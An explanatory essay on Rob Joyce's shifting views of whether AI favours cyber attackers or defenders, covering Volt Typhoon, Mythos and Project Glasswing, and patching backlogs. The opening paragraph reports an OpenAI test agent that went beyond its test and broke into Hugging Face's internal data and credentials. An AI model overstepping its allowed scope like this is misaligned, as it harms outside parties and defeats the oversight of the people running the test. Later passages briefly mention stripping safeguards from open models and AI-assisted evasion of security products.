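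In July 2026 it emerged that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told it to. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with their safeguards turned off. Jamison (2026), in *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports that the agent went beyond the test and reached Hugging Face's internal data and credentials. Joyce compared the breach to the Morris Worm of 1988, which disrupted thousands of computers. According to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026), he called the breach a "watershed moment".

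Joyce's "near term" lasted a little over three years at most. People still decide whom to attack and what to do with the proceeds. But if an agent can do the technical work from start to finish, the person directing it no longer needs to be a good hacker, which makes Joyce's reason for not worrying about script kiddies much weaker. Dave Luber, who succeeded him at the NSA and spoke on the same panel in August 2026, warned that advanced AI could put sophisticated attacks within reach of a wider range of people. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Axios that removing the safeguards from an open-source model is already "trivial".

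## Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

Joyce thought AI would help defenders first. At the RSA Conference in April 2023, he called it "the accelerant for defense". According to Fordham University, he said at Fordham in January 2024 that "in the near term" AI was "absolutely an advantage for the defense".

He was thinking mainly of tedious work. A large network produces far more logs, or records of what its users and machines have done, than anyone can read. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said at RSA that AI showed promise at "rote things at scale", such as searching those logs for patterns and matching them against known software flaws. He did not expect attackers to get "some magical technical capability" from it. So his claim rested on two beliefs, that AI was good at spotting intruders and that it was not yet good at finding new ways to break in. The first has held up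 fairly well, but he had abandoned the second by September 2025.

### How AI helped to find Volt Typhoon

Joyce's main example was Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign whose hackers got past antivirus programs by logging in with stolen passwords. According to The Cipher Brief, they targeted American telecommunications, energy, transport and water systems, and sometimes created new accounts. They connected through hacked routers in the United States, so their logins seemed to come from ordinary American addresses.

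An intruder can't learn from a stolen password how its owner usually behaves. Suppose an engineer at a water company logs in on weekday mornings and opens the same three systems. If someone uses the engineer's account to list every user on the network at 3 a.m., software trained on the engineer's usual activity can flag it, even if the account has permission to do so. An analyst can then ask the engineer about it.

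The method can miss an intruder who was already inside when the software learned what normal activity on the network looked like, because it treats that intruder's activity as normal too. A patient intruder can also imitate the account's real owner. In March 2024, ten months after the campaign became public, Joyce said that the government was still finding victims. He called AI "one of the tools" and didn't say how many intrusions it had uncovered.

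Most of this technology is also older than ChatGPT. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the office that investigates government programmes for Congress, notes that defenders have used various kinds of AI for decades. Anomaly detection does not need an LLM, so Volt Typhoon is weak evidence about whether generative AI favours the defence. Nor is it evidence that AI helped the Chinese hackers get in, which TechRadar's headline implied. The NSA's AI Security Center, which Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) covered that September, has the different purpose of keeping AI systems safe from theft and sabotage and promoting their secure use in defence.

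### The cost of false alarms

Intruders are rare, which makes them hard to detect even with a very accurate tool. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a network records a million logins, ten of them hostile, and a detector catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so analysts receive roughly 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or a month of one person's work.

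At CSIS, Joyce said that NSA analysts were overwhelmed and that a tool would help them even if it was "only 90 percent right on the things it surfaces". The detector in the example raises nine true alerts, so to be 90% right it could raise only one false one. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

A second check can help. If it keeps 90% of the hostile logins and only 1% of the harmless ones, about eight real alerts and ten false ones remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and often they don't. An employee on a business trip, for example, may log in from a new address, at an odd hour and on an unfamiliar laptop, so both checks may flag the same harmless login.

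A tool that is usually wrong can still be useful. Joyce also told CSIS that a single starting point lets analysts "unwind that ball of string", so one confirmed hostile login may lead them to the other nine. A month's work is worth it to find foreign spies in a power company, but a small business with no analyst gets little from 1,009 alerts.

LLMs may be most useful to defenders here, because they could do much of the checking. In *The Age of Agents Has Already Begun* (2026), a post on his website, Joyce described a move from tools that queue alerts for people to agents that respond on their own. Speed matters against an intruder who is also using AI, but false alarms do more damage when an agent acts on them by itself. If an agent had locked every account behind the 1,009 alerts, it would have shut out up to 1,000 legitimate users to stop nine hostile logins.

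### How Joyce changed his mind about zero-days

In April 2023 Joyce said that within the next year AI would not be able to find all the zero-days in a piece of software. He later told Lyons that at RSA in 2024 he had advised people not to worry about a "zero-day AI armageddon". In a 2024 conference interview, he told The Cipher Brief that AI's ability to find such flaws was "just not there yet", and that defenders had the advantage because computers excel at detecting anomalies in large amounts of data.

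By April 2025, Joyce was "increasingly worried". He expected AI to become good at finding flaws that year, and to be able by 2025 or 2026 to write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in.

That September, at a Google security conference, Joyce said that AI was already better than people at finding flaws. He cited XBOW, an AI agent that had topped the leaderboard at HackerOne, a service through which outsiders report flaws to companies. XBOW had an advantage partly because, as he pointed out, it does not need to sleep or eat.

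Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own software, so better flaw-finding need not favour attackers. But "we suck at patching," Joyce said in the same talk, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He thought Google and other large companies might fix their flaws quickly, but much technology no longer gets updates or has nobody to install them.

In April 2026, a day after Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos, Joyce published *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026). He wrote that he had been warning for more than a year that AI would "rewrite the offense-defense balance". That slightly overstates his public record, because the interview he linked to was just under a year old and he was still reassuring people in 2024. But his forecast in that interview was good, because Mythos could write exploits and arrived within the period he had given. He now expected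 adversaries to have the same abilities in six to eighteen months, or between October 2026 and October 2027.

### What Mythos and Project Glasswing found

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the first version, Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The aim was to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

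Mythos had already found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

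Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic sells these models, so it benefits from impressive totals. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives one reason to discount those totals in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

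Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks, but those attacks test more than the ability to find flaws. If Schneier is right, the outlook for defenders is worse, because withholding Mythos achieves little when attackers can find flaws just as well with models that anyone can use.

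### How quickly people fix the flaws

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, the software's maintainers have written a patch, and users have installed it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
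| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The rate for real flaws is probably higher, since 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check and some of those will be mistaken. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

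Garrity's count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much lower, at 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. He used Anthropic's public list of individual findings, whereas the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared Garrity's criticisms with Anthropic's figures and concluded that some were sound and others rested on a misreading.

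Even by the higher count, patching is far behind. In those eight weeks, Anthropic's models identified 11,813 more possible flaws, or about 57 for each new patch. At 26 patches a week, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports they already had.

By October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) was describing human checking as the bottleneck, and some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. The new service sends participating projects more reports without an outside check, which moves some of the checking to the maintainers. Garrity reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 such reports. Its maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

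Companies can move faster with their own code. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Cornelißen points out that the public count excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Joyce had drawn a similar distinction in September 2025 between the big technology companies and everyone else.

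A patch also has to reach the machines that need it. A November 2026 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) warned that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. According to the letter, governments and companies took their sites offline in October while they patched decades-old flaws that AI had uncovered in PHP, software behind millions of websites. Delay is dangerous because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what a patch fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed it.

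On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before disclosing serious flaws, and 45 days for others. A long wait is only useful if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's list already marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and Garrity thinks the long delays gave other people time to find the same flaws first. Attackers could also find a flaw independently. But the shorter deadline gives overworked maintainers a third as much time to fix a serious flaw.

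The most reassuring figure is Garrity's finding that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But defenders found and reported all of those flaws, so the figure excludes any zero-days that attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves.

### Competing views of the balance

Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues that AI favours defence because it is good at detection and poor at deception. A hacker who wants to stay inside a network has to keep deceiving the people who run it, while a defender can leave much of the search to pattern-recognition software. Volt Typhoon fits this argument well. The phishing experiments count against it because automated emails fooled many recipients. So does the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude did most of the hacking. Exploiting an unknown software flaw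 may also require little deception until the intruder has to hide.

Attackers can also use AI to practise evading detection. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which someone had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to see what would get past them. It is much harder to practise against one company's private record of normal behaviour than against an antivirus program that anyone can buy, so anomaly detection may keep its value longer than antivirus does.

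Andrew Lohn thinks there is no single answer to whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines how progress in AI would affect nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. The evidence since then supports him. Mozilla, which can find and fix flaws in its own browser, has probably gained from AI. A hospital with equipment that its maker no longer updates has probably lost, because attackers can now find the flaws more easily and the hospital still cannot fix them.

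The Five Eyes agencies were more concerned with timing in their statement of June 2026. In *Attack With AI, Defend With AI*, Dragu (2026) reported an intelligence warning, apparently the same one, that the leading models would pose serious cybersecurity risks within a few months. Attackers could benefit first even if defenders eventually benefit more. An attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available, while a defender who uses it to find a flaw still has to write, test and install the fix. Anthropic similarly predicts much safer software in the long run but a risky period before then.

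Joyce sounded more hopeful by July 2026. In *Same Tools, Different Sides* (2026), written after a panel at Mastercard, he was "highly optimistic" that defensive AI could fix many existing weaknesses and deal with outdated software. He also wrote that models like Mythos were mainly exposing "known vulnerabilities", which seems to conflict with his alarm about zero-days in April, though he may have meant familiar kinds of flaw. His optimism is more convincing for software that someone still maintains. In April he had also worried about industrial systems and devices that will never receive another update, and advised organisations to retire any they could not defend.
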